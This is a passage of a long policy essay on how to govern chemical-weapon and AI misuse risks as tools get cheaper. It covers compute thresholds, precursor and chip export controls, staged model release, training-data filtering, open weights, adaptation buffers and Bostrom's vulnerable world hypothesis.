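In her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued that rules built on a fixed compute threshold are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere makes a similar case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*, though it grants that compute is easy to measure and compare across systems. Cohere sells AI models and has an interest in lighter rules, but the objections should still be judged on the evidence.

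If algorithms improved at either of the two rates measured for image classification, which may not apply to language models, then in about two and a half or four years a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match one that now takes 10²⁶. Cheaper chips, by contrast, bring more developers above a threshold. At Karpathy's price, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $18 million. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the same amount of computation will cost under $600,000 in ten years. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more and more models that would once have caused concern, and cover more that are ordinary for their time.

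The first of these errors may already have happened. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 but was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the European and Californian thresholds. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. If that estimate is right, California's rules would cover OpenAI only if it had trained another model above the Californian threshold.

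Distillation also makes training compute a poor way for regulators to judge what a model can do. The compute used to train the teacher model is not part of the student's own training run, and copying a teacher's ability will usually take far less compute than developing it.

A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing a model uses after training. A user can let a reasoning model work for longer, or ask it for a hundred answers and keep the best, and both can improve results without adding to the training total. This gap is less serious when the extra computing costs money every time and a regulator can test a large model with a generous computing allowance. It is more serious for models below the threshold, since a law may not require anyone to test them.

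Small specialised models are the hardest case for a size rule. Offenders who adapt image models to make abuse images need far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and so did the developers of MegaSyn. Lawmakers can still ban what people do with such models, but they cannot use a compute threshold to identify who has one.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a critical article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts thresholds for a temporary purpose. The 2023 executive order was mainly a way to make a few large companies talk to the government, and a rough number was enough for that. The article opposes using thresholds in lasting rules that impose costs on developers. It also discusses decentralised training, in which a developer spreads the work over computers in many places. The number of operations would stay the same, but no single cloud company would see the whole run,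 so it would be harder for outsiders to check the developer's figure.

Defenders and critics agree that the threshold should change. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) calls for a mechanism to update it, and Hooker suggested thresholds that adjust as the field changes. Raising the threshold as models grow would keep the number of regulated models manageable. It would also exempt older models that had become no safer, which is acceptable if regulators have already tested them and found nothing serious. If the worry is misuse by people with small budgets, the threshold would have to be lowered instead.

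### Whether a lower threshold would help

Under the inspection rules for chemical plants, lowering a threshold can make a visit to any one site less likely. For Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals, the yearly limit on inspections in a country is three plus 5% of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20, which a country reaches at 340 sites. If a lower threshold raised that number to 3,400, inspectors could still make only 20 visits a year, and the average chance of a visit to any one site would fall from about 6% a year to 0.6%.

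Most of the additional sites would be harmless. The smallest might have more versatile equipment than a large plant that makes the same product all year, so a few would deserve attention. But knowing about them would help only if members paid for more inspections.

Lowering the 100-gram limit for Schedule 1 laboratories would add far fewer sites, and it might occasionally catch a trained chemist misusing a lawful laboratory. But even a one-gram limit would not make a secret laboratory easier to find, because someone planning a poisoning will not submit a declaration.

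Lowering a compute threshold has a better chance of catching the right cases, because the developers it applies to mostly work publicly. A company that wants customers cannot easily hide a new model. Reducing the European threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would cover Kimi K2.5. Anyone who publishes a model that strong could supply thousands of other people, so covering one more open model could matter a great deal.

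The extra work from a lower threshold would depend on how many more models it covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 10 of them have a dangerous capability, while 500 exceed 10²⁴ and 15 do. The lower threshold would cover 450 more models, five of them dangerous. That may be worthwhile if the only duty is to fill in a form. If each model needs months of expert testing, the testers might do better to spend longer on the first 50.

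The Convention partly deals with this by using two thresholds. Declaration levels for Schedule 2 chemicals are one-tenth of the levels at which inspections can begin, according to the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). European AI policy has a similar division. Guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 use 10²³ FLOP as a rough test for the lighter duties on general-purpose models. Simple notification at a low threshold, with testing only where a model's benchmark results or intended use give a reason for it, would find more models like Kimi without overwhelming the testers.

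Lowering a size threshold stops working long before it covers the smallest models. A threshold low enough to cover a model the size of AlphaFold would also cover models that students train for homework. At that scale, lawmakers would have to define models by their subject or purpose, as the executive order began to do for biology. They would then need to know in advance which subjects to name, which is the problem chemists have with the schedules.

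## Controls on suppliers, laboratory services and model releases

A size rule depends on people declaring the size, and a person planning a poisoning will not do so. But that person still has to get materials, equipment or software from somewhere, and the supplier can ask questions. A chokepoint is a supplier or service that many users depend on and where someone can check access. It works well when there are few suppliers, users have no easy substitute, and the supplier can find out who the buyer is.

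A dangerous buyer needs only one careless supplier, so controls weaken as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently has a 90% chance of refusing the buyer. The chance that all *n* suppliers would refuse is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten suppliers and about 0.5% for 50.

Reporting can make up for this. If suppliers also report every refusal, and the police follow up 30% of the reports, the chance that the police follow up at least one of five refusals is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A trade with many sellers can still be a chokepoint if the sellers report suspicious orders.

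### Asking who the buyer is

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) applies this idea to explosives precursors. It shows in detail how a check at the point of sale can work, though it does not cover poisons. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use the restricted chemicals above set concentrations, but a member state may license people to have stronger products, up to a second, higher limit. Before granting a licence, officials must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether they have a criminal record anywhere in the EU.

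Businesses can buy the restricted chemicals, but they have to prove their identity, give their company details and state their intended use. The seller then judges whether that use fits the buyer's trade. Sellers keep the information for 18 months, and they don't have to repeat the check within a year if a customer's orders stay much the same.

Sellers must report a suspicious order within 24 hours of judging it suspicious, even if they refused it. Possible signs include an unusual quantity, or a customer who can't plausibly explain the purchase or won't prove who they are. Unlike the inspection thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention, these criteria can catch a small order. Online marketplaces must also report suspicious orders, which gives the authorities a single point of contact for many small sellers.

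Exempting businesses also limits the harm to legitimate users. Iraq's restrictions on chlorine hurt people because the main buyers used it to treat drinking water. The EU's approach would let a waterworks keep buying a restricted chemical, and the burden would fall mostly on hobbyists.

It is hard to tell how many attacks the regulation has prevented, because a list of attacks leaves out anyone who gave up after a shop refused to serve them. The European Commission lists attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green and Lyon between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives. The EU had adopted its first regulation on these chemicals in 2013, so that version did not stop everyone. The 2019 regulation replaced it with stricter rules.

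The Commission is already preparing another revision. It announced the work in July 2024 to address shortcomings found in an evaluation, and held a consultation that ended in June 2025, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian summary of the plan.

EU rules on drug precursors are further along. In December 2025 the Commission proposed merging two regulations from 2004 and 2005. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the aims are to reduce paperwork and make the rules easier to adapt as drug markets change. Lawmakers have apparently found drug lists as hard to keep up to date as the chemical weapons schedules. The merged rules would cover possession, use and the work of intermediaries as well as sales and trade, according to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, but they were still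 only a proposal in June 2026.

### An American programme that lapsed

The United States used to regulate security at facilities that held dangerous chemicals. Its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, were meant to stop terrorists from stealing chemicals or attacking a plant. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, says that about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities counted as high-risk, mainly because of the quantities and concentrations they held. These sites had to meet 18 security standards, and government inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

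The programme ended on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer break (Axios, 2023). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer inspect facilities or make them report their chemicals, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. More than three years later, GAO still describes the programme as discontinued.

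Officials and industry both said the most important loss was the vetting of staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA was checking about 500,000 people when the programme ended, and over the years it had found some who were on the list. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year. Companies cannot do it themselves because they have no access to the watchlist. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting to companies that want it, but CISA did not agree.

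ChemLock, a voluntary programme, now offers free security advice and assessments, but CISA cut back some of these services in 2025. Its active staff supporting the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

Nobody seems to have measured the effects of the lapse, which could have shown how much such a programme matters. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed them, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. The best available evidence is that companies and industry associations told GAO they missed the vetting. That deserves some weight because businesses don't usually object to less regulation.

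Smaller production equipment does not weaken controls on large chemical sites, because industrial chemicals still come from those sites. Islamic State relied heavily on captured stocks in its first year of chemical attacks. But the programme chose sites mainly by what they held in bulk, so it was not designed to protect every small stock that someone could use for a single poisoning.

### What a laboratory can ask

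Cloud laboratories look like a good place to apply controls, because probably only two or three rent general-purpose facilities to the public, and each has its customers' names, affiliations and payment details. The weakness is that customers could instead hire contract research organisations to do their experiments.

Governments could use export controls to make these laboratories check their customers. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) trace an order from the first contract to the final result to work out what would need a licence. They use the control lists of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate export controls on chemical and biological weapons materials.

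| What crosses the border | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| A listed chemical sent to the laboratory, or a listed product sent back | It might, as with any other export |
| An unlisted chemical | Yes, if the exporter knows or the authorities have warned that it may be for a weapons programme |
| Instructions and results | Possibly, but most would probably count as basic research, which is exempt |
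| Use of the laboratory's software through a website | Governments disagree on whether this is an export |
| Help from the laboratory's staff | Unclear, and it depends on the case |

Export law is clearest when somebody ships a physical substance. This is somewhat reassuring about lone poisoners, who need the substance itself, but less so about states, which have their own production facilities and might gain more from data. Brockmann and colleagues think a cloud laboratory could help mainly with development and testing, and that nobody could use one for military-scale production without detection.

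Some providers already screen the experiments customers request as a company practice. Orders for listed chemicals are fairly easy to spot, but Brockmann and colleagues find few other warning signs, particularly when the work involves a new substance. They also question how well a provider can verify that a customer belongs to a university. Such a check would probably hinder a small group more than a state in most cases.

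The complete record that an automated laboratory keeps could help investigators after the fact. But in many countries prosecutors have to prove that an exporter intended to break the law, which is difficult when employees did nothing beyond setting up the order. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that officials contact providers early, partly because a company that has been warned can't later claim ignorance. A 2014 Canadian evaluation of biosecurity rules found that raising awareness was a more cost-effective way to get compliance.

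In June 2025 a researcher proposed going further, telling an advisory committee of the US Commerce Department that export controls on cloud laboratories and robotics could help the country stay ahead in combining AI with biotechnology (Dress, 2025, *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears*). Controls meant to keep a national lead would be aimed at rival states, so an American customer could still order from an American laboratory.

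### Planning software and the OPCW's advice

Synthesis-planning programs are harder to control than laboratories because some of them are free to download. The OPCW working group on AI suggests possible measures for companies that run these programs themselves: they could verify users' identities and purposes, block requests for prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The group took these ideas partly from work on biology.

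Four of the group's 16 recommendations concern suppliers and the people around them:

- Recommendation 2 asks the OPCW to monitor automated laboratories formally, working with their developers and running exercises based on real uses.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer planning software, with special attention to products the public can use without any verification, and to make these companies aware of the risks.
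- Recommendation 5 proposes partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and journals.
- Recommendation 6 calls for a list of signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could learn to recognise.

The last of these is needed because records of chemical purchases are incomplete when a customer never handles the chemicals. The customer's requests may then be the first thing anyone could notice.

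Most people flagged for possible misuse will be honest, however, because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose that 100,000 people use planning software and one of them wants to make a weapon. A warning sign that flags 90% of dangerous users and 1% of honest ones would flag about 1,000 honest users, so a flagged user would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being the dangerous one. A flag might justify asking about the purpose of the work, but it would hardly justify a police raid.

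Requiring two independent signs would wrongly flag far fewer honest users. If suspicious purchases also wrongly flag 1% of honest users, only about ten honest users would show both signs. But this would require combining records from software companies and chemical suppliers, and drug companies pay for private software partly to keep their unreleased molecules secret.

None of the four recommendations binds a vendor. The group says that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, their slides on the group's report, Hotchkiss and Mousannif say that political considerations rest with the Director-General and the member states. A company that ignored the OPCW's outreach would face no penalty unless a government passed its own law.

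Persuasion may still help at this stage. The MegaSyn team had overlooked misuse until somebody asked about it, and other developers may have too. Journals could also ask about misuse before publishing a dangerous method. The group notes that the US National Academies brought together editors and scientific societies in 2025 to discuss this for computer models of biological agents.

### Chips and rented computing

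Advanced AI chips are a better chokepoint than anything in chemistry. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. The United States has used this concentration since October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. These controls are legally binding, though successive administrations have changed which chips they cover.

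Export controls on chips can slow a rival government or a large foreign company, but they do little to restrict individuals, who in most countries can buy a gaming graphics card powerful enough to run a useful model.

Companies that rent out chips could check their customers as banks do. Checks by a few large companies could cover much of the market, although UNIDIR (2024) lists this concentration among the challenges of governing cloud computing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The department does not appear to have made the rule final, so companies in the United States still decide for themselves on most checks of who rents computing power.

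Even under a strict rule, a computing provider would learn much more about customers who run large jobs than about those who run small ones. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, training a model like Kimi K2.5 would occupy about 2,000 modern chips for 12 weeks, which a provider could hardly overlook. Karpathy's version of GPT-2 used eight chips for three hours, which looks like thousands of other small jobs. Adapting a published model for a harmful purpose can also take very little computing.

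Checks on chip rentals are most useful for finding organisations that train powerful models, but there are few such organisations and most announce their models anyway. People who later misuse those models may never need to rent a chip.

### Holding back the model or the data

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers is the model's only supplier and can decide who gets access first. Companies do this voluntarily. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it was worried about misuse. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

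Staged access works until somebody publishes a good enough substitute. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, two young researchers released a model of the same size that they had trained themselves. For today's leading models, a substitute probably takes six to ten months to appear. During that time the developer can watch how people use the model and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the extortionists it caught.

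Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. They already filter data for quality because, as Alampara and colleagues report, smaller, better datasets can produce better models. Filtering for safety uses similar methods, but mistakes matter more.

ChemPile, a large collection of chemistry data, used a program trained to pick out chemistry papers from a wider set. The program had an F1 score of 0.77 against experts' labels. This score combines the share of chosen papers that were about chemistry with the share of chemistry papers that the program found. If the two shares were equal, the program missed 23% of the chemistry papers. A safety filter could be set to miss less, but it would then remove more harmless chemistry.

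Chemical datasets also vary widely in size, with the largest in ChemPile about three million times the size of the smallest. People could easily overlook a small but dangerous source in such a collection, though a model might also learn less from material that appears only once or twice in its training data.

The evidence from biology is encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This did not noticeably weaken the models' other abilities. The models still performed poorly on the filtered subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could use dangerous information supplied in a question.

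Filtering a model's training data is one of the few safeguards that can still work after the weights are published, because the resulting gap in knowledge, unlike a closed account or a refusal, is present in every copy. Filtering may work less well for chemistry, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to answer ordinary questions about medicines and pesticides.

### The argument over published weights

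A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't get the copies back after release. This is a good reason to delay when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. It does not settle how long to wait, because delay also harms everyone who would have used the model well.

Neither the United States nor the EU generally bans publishing model weights, so for now developers decide whether to release them. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

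Defenders of open models argue first that researchers need them, and the evidence for this is strong. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments depended on full access to the models, and Karpathy's public code let other people speed up his training method within weeks. Outsiders can also test an open model without asking its developer, whereas they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos 5 can do without its safeguards.

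Competition is another benefit that users can measure. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the open models cost less to run than Claude, in one case far less. A small company testing its own defences saves the same money as a criminal, and the tests can't show which of them gains more from cheaper access.

Access for poorer countries matters to defenders too. A university that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if its budget shrinks or a foreign company withdraws the service. A similar argument applies to open science and remote laboratories. The OPCW group says cloud laboratories can give researchers access to advanced equipment they don't have nearby, and export controls on the service could take that access away. These benefits are plausible, but most of the evidence is about what the tools make possible rather than what poorer countries have gained from them.

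Defenders of open models mainly answer safety concerns by saying that critics must show how much these models add to the danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called this the marginal risk and found that research had not yet measured it well for several kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but it told the government to keep monitoring the risks. Both judgements are more than two years old and predate much stronger open models. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but like uplift it depends on the baseline used for comparison.

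The evidence against open weights is strongest for sexual abuse images, because offenders already share adapted models that no developer can withdraw. Open models also have weak safeguards against hacking, but most documented hacking cases so far involve closed models. There is no public case of an open model helping someone make a chemical weapon, and trials of closed models in biology found that they gave at most modest help with practical work.

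A single policy for all open models would therefore be hard to justify. Developers should filter an image generator carefully before release, even if it is small and far from the frontier. They may need to delay a language model that is good at hacking for longer, so that defenders can use it first. The case for withholding a model because of chemistry alone is weaker as long as its users can't get the materials.

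### When people own the tools

A check on access lasts only as long as the user has to come back to the supplier.

| Control | Status in late 2026 | Effect once people own the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on buyers of explosives precursors | EU law, with a revision in preparation | Continues, because the owner needs more material |
| Security rules for US chemical sites | Lapsed in 2023; voluntary advice remains | None at present; a revived programme would still help |
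| Screening by cloud laboratories | Practice at some companies; export law applies to some orders | Lost for work done on a private machine |
| User checks by planning-software companies | Voluntary; the OPCW group recommends outreach | Lost for programs that run locally |
| Export controls on AI chips | US law | Continue for new chips, not those already sold |
| Identity checks on people who rent chips | Mostly company practice; a US rule proposed | Lost for anyone with a suitable computer |
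| Staged access to models | Company practice | Lost once an equally good open model appears |
| Filtering of training data | Company practice | Partly continues in every copy |
| Limits on publishing weights | Developer's choice in most cases | No effect on copies already released |

Precursor controls remain most effective in chemistry because chemical equipment uses up ingredients. Someone with a fully equipped home laboratory still has to keep buying them, and each order gives a seller another chance to notice something suspicious. If a seller has an independent 10% chance of finding each order suspicious, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten orders will seem suspicious. Smaller equipment reduces this advantage if its owner needs only one small order, but doesn't remove it.

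Cheaper laboratory equipment makes checks by laboratories and staff matter less, so rules on precursor chemicals matter more. The seller of a laboratory robot could check the buyer, but only once, and open-hardware designs use parts that also go into ordinary machines. If governments have limited money for enforcement, it seems better spent on controlling the chemicals than the robots.

Once someone has a model's weights and a computer, they can run the model repeatedly without buying anything equivalent to a chemical precursor. The strongest points of control come earlier, at the chips, the training run and the decision to publish the weights, and they apply to a fairly small number of companies.

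## Preparing for capabilities that have already spread

For software especially, controls on access mostly buy time. How much that time is worth depends on what defenders do with it.

### The time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

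Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She is open to all three measures but rejects the aim of blocking access indefinitely, because regulators would have to watch more people each year as a given capability got cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

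Pilz and colleagues give similar advice about what they call the critical period. They want governments to require leading developers to test their models and share the results. Governments could then restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment, and pay for defences. But a developer may not notice a dangerous capability until the model is in use, when part of the period has already passed.

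The buffer is the time between when defenders get a clear warning of a capability and when it becomes widely available. Defenders can lengthen it by delaying wide availability or by getting the warning earlier, and Toner supports both. If open models trail closed ones by four months, a correct forecast made eight months before the first closed model arrives gives defenders a year. Getting the same year through delay would mean persuading every open developer to wait eight months longer.

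Forecasts can also be wrong. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The Boston laboratory trial that summer found no measurable increase in how many novices finished the core tasks. The warning may therefore have been early, which is less harmful than a late one. If it was right, that buffer has probably ended, because open models closely follow closed ones.

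### What fits into four months

Estimates of how far open models lag start at around four months, and estimates for models that run on a home computer go up to around twelve. Published figures on patching, equipment and legislation suggest how much defenders could finish in four months or in twelve.

| Task | Example | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch software | Half of serious flaws fixed within 55 days | At least a fifth probably still open | About 8% still open |
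| Develop and install new detectors | A US programme ran for 54 months and ended without them | Nothing installed | Nothing installed |
| Pass a law | California's SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of an earlier bill | Not in force | Not in force |
| Add a poison to a treaty's lists | Novichok agents, 27 months after the Salisbury attack | Not listed | Not listed |

The patching figures come from Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and measures time from the day a patch became available. If organisations kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, 22% would still be open after four months and 1% after a year. In fact, about 8% were still open after a year, because some organisations are very slow to patch.

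The detector example is pessimistic. According to GAO, the US Department of Homeland Security approved a new generation of air samplers to detect biological attacks in October 2009 and cancelled the purchase in April 2014. A hospital can buy protective suits already on the market much faster than a department can develop a new machine.

Even so, only patching can comfortably be done within either buffer. Equipment and legal powers have to be in place before the warning comes. Legislators can give an agency standing powers, as the EU did when it let the Commission change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation. Toner's suggestions include helping operators of power grids and similar systems prepare for AI-driven attacks, planning how the economy would recover from one, and stockpiling protective equipment for outbreaks. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers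 the list as a sketch. She also thinks the approach could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures into three stages. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it so that the attempt does less damage, or remedy the damage afterwards. The paper's examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the stages also fit the harms most relevant to cheaper tools.

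| Harm | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Arrest people who sell attack tools | Patch software | Restore data from backups |
| Fake sexual images | Prosecute makers and teach pupils about the harm | Block known images from being uploaded | Take images down and support victims |
| Chemical attack | Report suspicious buyers of precursors | Install detectors and supply masks | Treat the injured and trace the attacker |

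Because the stages come one after another, their effects multiply. If each one halved the harm that reached it, an eighth would be left. But if cheaper tools had made attacks twenty times as common, the total harm would still be two and a half times what it was before. To cancel out a twentyfold rise, each stage would have to remove about 63% of the harm that reached it.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting as AI changes. Lennart Heim co-wrote both their paper and the one by Pilz and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement is not independent support. Toner reached much the same position separately. None of the three publications measures how well adaptation has worked.

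### Software flaws

Whether defence can keep up depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending with a given technology. One measure is how much a defender must spend to cancel out each extra dollar an attacker spends. Pilz and colleagues cite a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that the balance changes in very different ways across military scenarios as both sides invest more. Missiles, for example, probably favour the attacker.

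A tool that finds software flaws can favour either side, depending on how good it is. Take a program with 20 unknown flaws, and let its maker and a group of attackers use the same tool, which finds each flaw with probability *p*. The attackers can exploit a flaw only if they find it and the maker doesn't. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of exploitable flaws is

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

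This comes to 1.8 with a tool that finds 10% of flaws, 5 with one that finds half, and 1.8 again with one that finds 90%. So better tools make the program less safe at first and safer later.

A head start helps the maker a great deal. If the maker's model finds 90% of the flaws while the attackers' model still finds only half, an average of one exploitable flaw remains. But users also have to install the fixes. If 78% have done so, as the simple estimate for four months implies, the average user is exposed to about three flaws. If 92% have, the average is 1.7. Slow patching can therefore remove most of the advantage of having the better model.

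This calculation probably overstates slightly how hard the maker's task is, because two copies of the same tool tend to find the same flaws. But it leaves out other problems. Attackers can use a published patch to learn where the flaw was, and some industrial equipment never gets updates. Defensive AI may also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person, and Pilz and colleagues point out that this creates new risks. They add that large developers may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that the defender's lead is smallest against states, which can train strong models themselves.

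Software defenders still seem able to beat attackers, at least in organisations that patch quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests can't confirm this, because nobody was defending the simulated networks.

### Toxic chemicals

The human body's vulnerability to poisons can't be patched like a software flaw, so defending people means detecting the chemical, keeping them from breathing or touching it, treating those who do, and working out who was responsible. A better AI model helps with some of these tasks, but people still need physical protection such as masks.

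AI may help most with detection. The OPCW working group on AI recommends combining sensors that measure different properties of a substance, because something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause a false reading in the other. A detector in a railway station that takes a reading every minute takes about 526,000 a year. If one reading in 1,000 is a false alarm, staff will face more than 500 false alarms a year and will soon ignore them. If the alarm sounds only when two such sensors both detect something, and their errors are independent, there will be a false alarm about once every two years. However, the pair will miss more real attacks than a single sensor would. If each sensor catches 95% of attacks, both will catch about 90%.

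Software can combine the readings better by weighting each sensor according to its known error rate than by waiting for both to agree. It can also learn to give less weight to a sensor in weather that affects it. The group describes a European project that used probabilities this way to combine data from fixed and mobile sensors.

AI could also help identify new poisons. Laboratories identify a substance by comparing its spectrum, a pattern rather like a fingerprint, with a library of known spectra. A poison that nobody has recorded has no match in the library. Models can now predict the spectra of millions of substances that nobody has made, or work backwards from a spectrum to a likely structure. This would have been useful when no public list included Novichok agents.

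How well these methods work in the field is much less certain. The group says that general-purpose models suit chemical data badly and that outsiders need to verify performance claims. It cites a fire-detection system that distinguished real smoke from e-cigarette vapour perfectly in tests. Engineers can check such a system against many real fires, but chemical attacks are so rare that a detector might run for decades without being exposed to one.

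Protective equipment works against many poisons, whoever made them, while treatment is more specific. Antidotes to nerve agents exist, but patients need them quickly, and there is no antidote to sulfur mustard. In the Tokyo subway attack, some hospital staff fell ill from sarin on their patients' clothes. Protective suits and a place to wash patients would largely have prevented this.

An attacker using chemicals has an advantage at the time of the attack, because they can choose one station while a city has to prepare for an attack at any of them. But a poison doesn't spread the way an infection can, and the attacker first has to get precursors from suppliers, who may report an unusual order.

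Forensic investigation of one chemical attack can prevent the next. Aum attacked Matsumoto nine months before it attacked the Tokyo subway, and a quicker investigation might have saved the people who died in Tokyo. According to the Ministry of Defence, scientists at the London conference in October 2026 discussed portable screening, signs of chemical exposure in the body, and ways to trace a chemical to its source. Damian Johnson, a senior official at the ministry, argued that better attribution would strengthen deterrence. His argument is more persuasive for states and groups that plan to strike repeatedly than for a lone attacker who expects to die.

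### When no defence would be enough

Some technologies might favour the attacker so heavily that adaptation fails altogether. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed so far, but one could be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an illustration, he imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. The version of his argument that concerns small groups goes roughly like this:

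1. People will keep inventing things, and nobody can uninvent a dangerous one.
2. Some future invention may let individuals or small groups devastate civilisation. Bostrom's threshold is harm at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or halving the world economy for more than a decade.
3. Among billions of people, a few would use it, even if it also ruined them.
4. The police can't reliably stop every such person before they act, and governments can't reliably cooperate on a worldwide danger.

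If all four are true, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the fourth changes. Bostrom's wider hypothesis also covers technologies that reward states for striking first, and ones that let many people each do a little damage that adds up to ruin. He claims only that the hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously.

His argument depends on how quickly small risks add up. Suppose a million people could use such a technology in an attack, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one attack would be about 10% a year and over 99% in 50 years. If police stopped 99 of every 100 attackers, the 50-year chance would still be about 5%, which is very high for an event that kills more than a billion people.

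Bostrom therefore considers preventive policing far stricter than any that exists. In one sketch, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when someone starts doing something forbidden. He pairs this with stronger global governance, because a single country that refused to take part could undo everyone else's efforts. He says both could stabilise a vulnerable world but acknowledges that they could also make tyranny easier.

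### Objections to watching everyone

The evidence for the second premise is weak. Aum's nerve agents killed at least 22 people, while Bostrom's threshold is well over a billion deaths. No chemical weapon in the hands of a small group comes close to that. Engineered diseases are a more plausible candidate, but nobody has shown that an individual could make one that deadly. A black ball may still appear, but the lack of one so far makes it hard to justify permanent surveillance to guard against a technology that nobody can name.

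Surveillance on that scale would also be easy to abuse. A government that could spot anyone mixing a poison could just as easily spot anyone organising a strike or talking to a journalist. Its opponents might never be able to remove it, so a system built to prevent a lasting catastrophe could cause a different one. Limiting the system to dangerous acts would require courts and officials whom the government could not replace at will.

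Mass surveillance would harm many innocent people even if its operators were honest. If software watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, it would flag 8,000 innocent people a day. Chemists, hobbyists and students would attract more than their share of suspicion because their ordinary work looks most like what the system searches for. Some would presumably choose other subjects, leaving society with fewer people able to design detectors and treatments.

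Toner writes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer. She thinks many others want only a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, and she advises them to say so. I don't think present evidence justifies surveilling everyone. As a narrower fallback, Pilz and colleagues suggest preparing ways to restrict capabilities early if they prove impossible to defend against, such as a moratorium on a specific line of research.

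### A global body short of money

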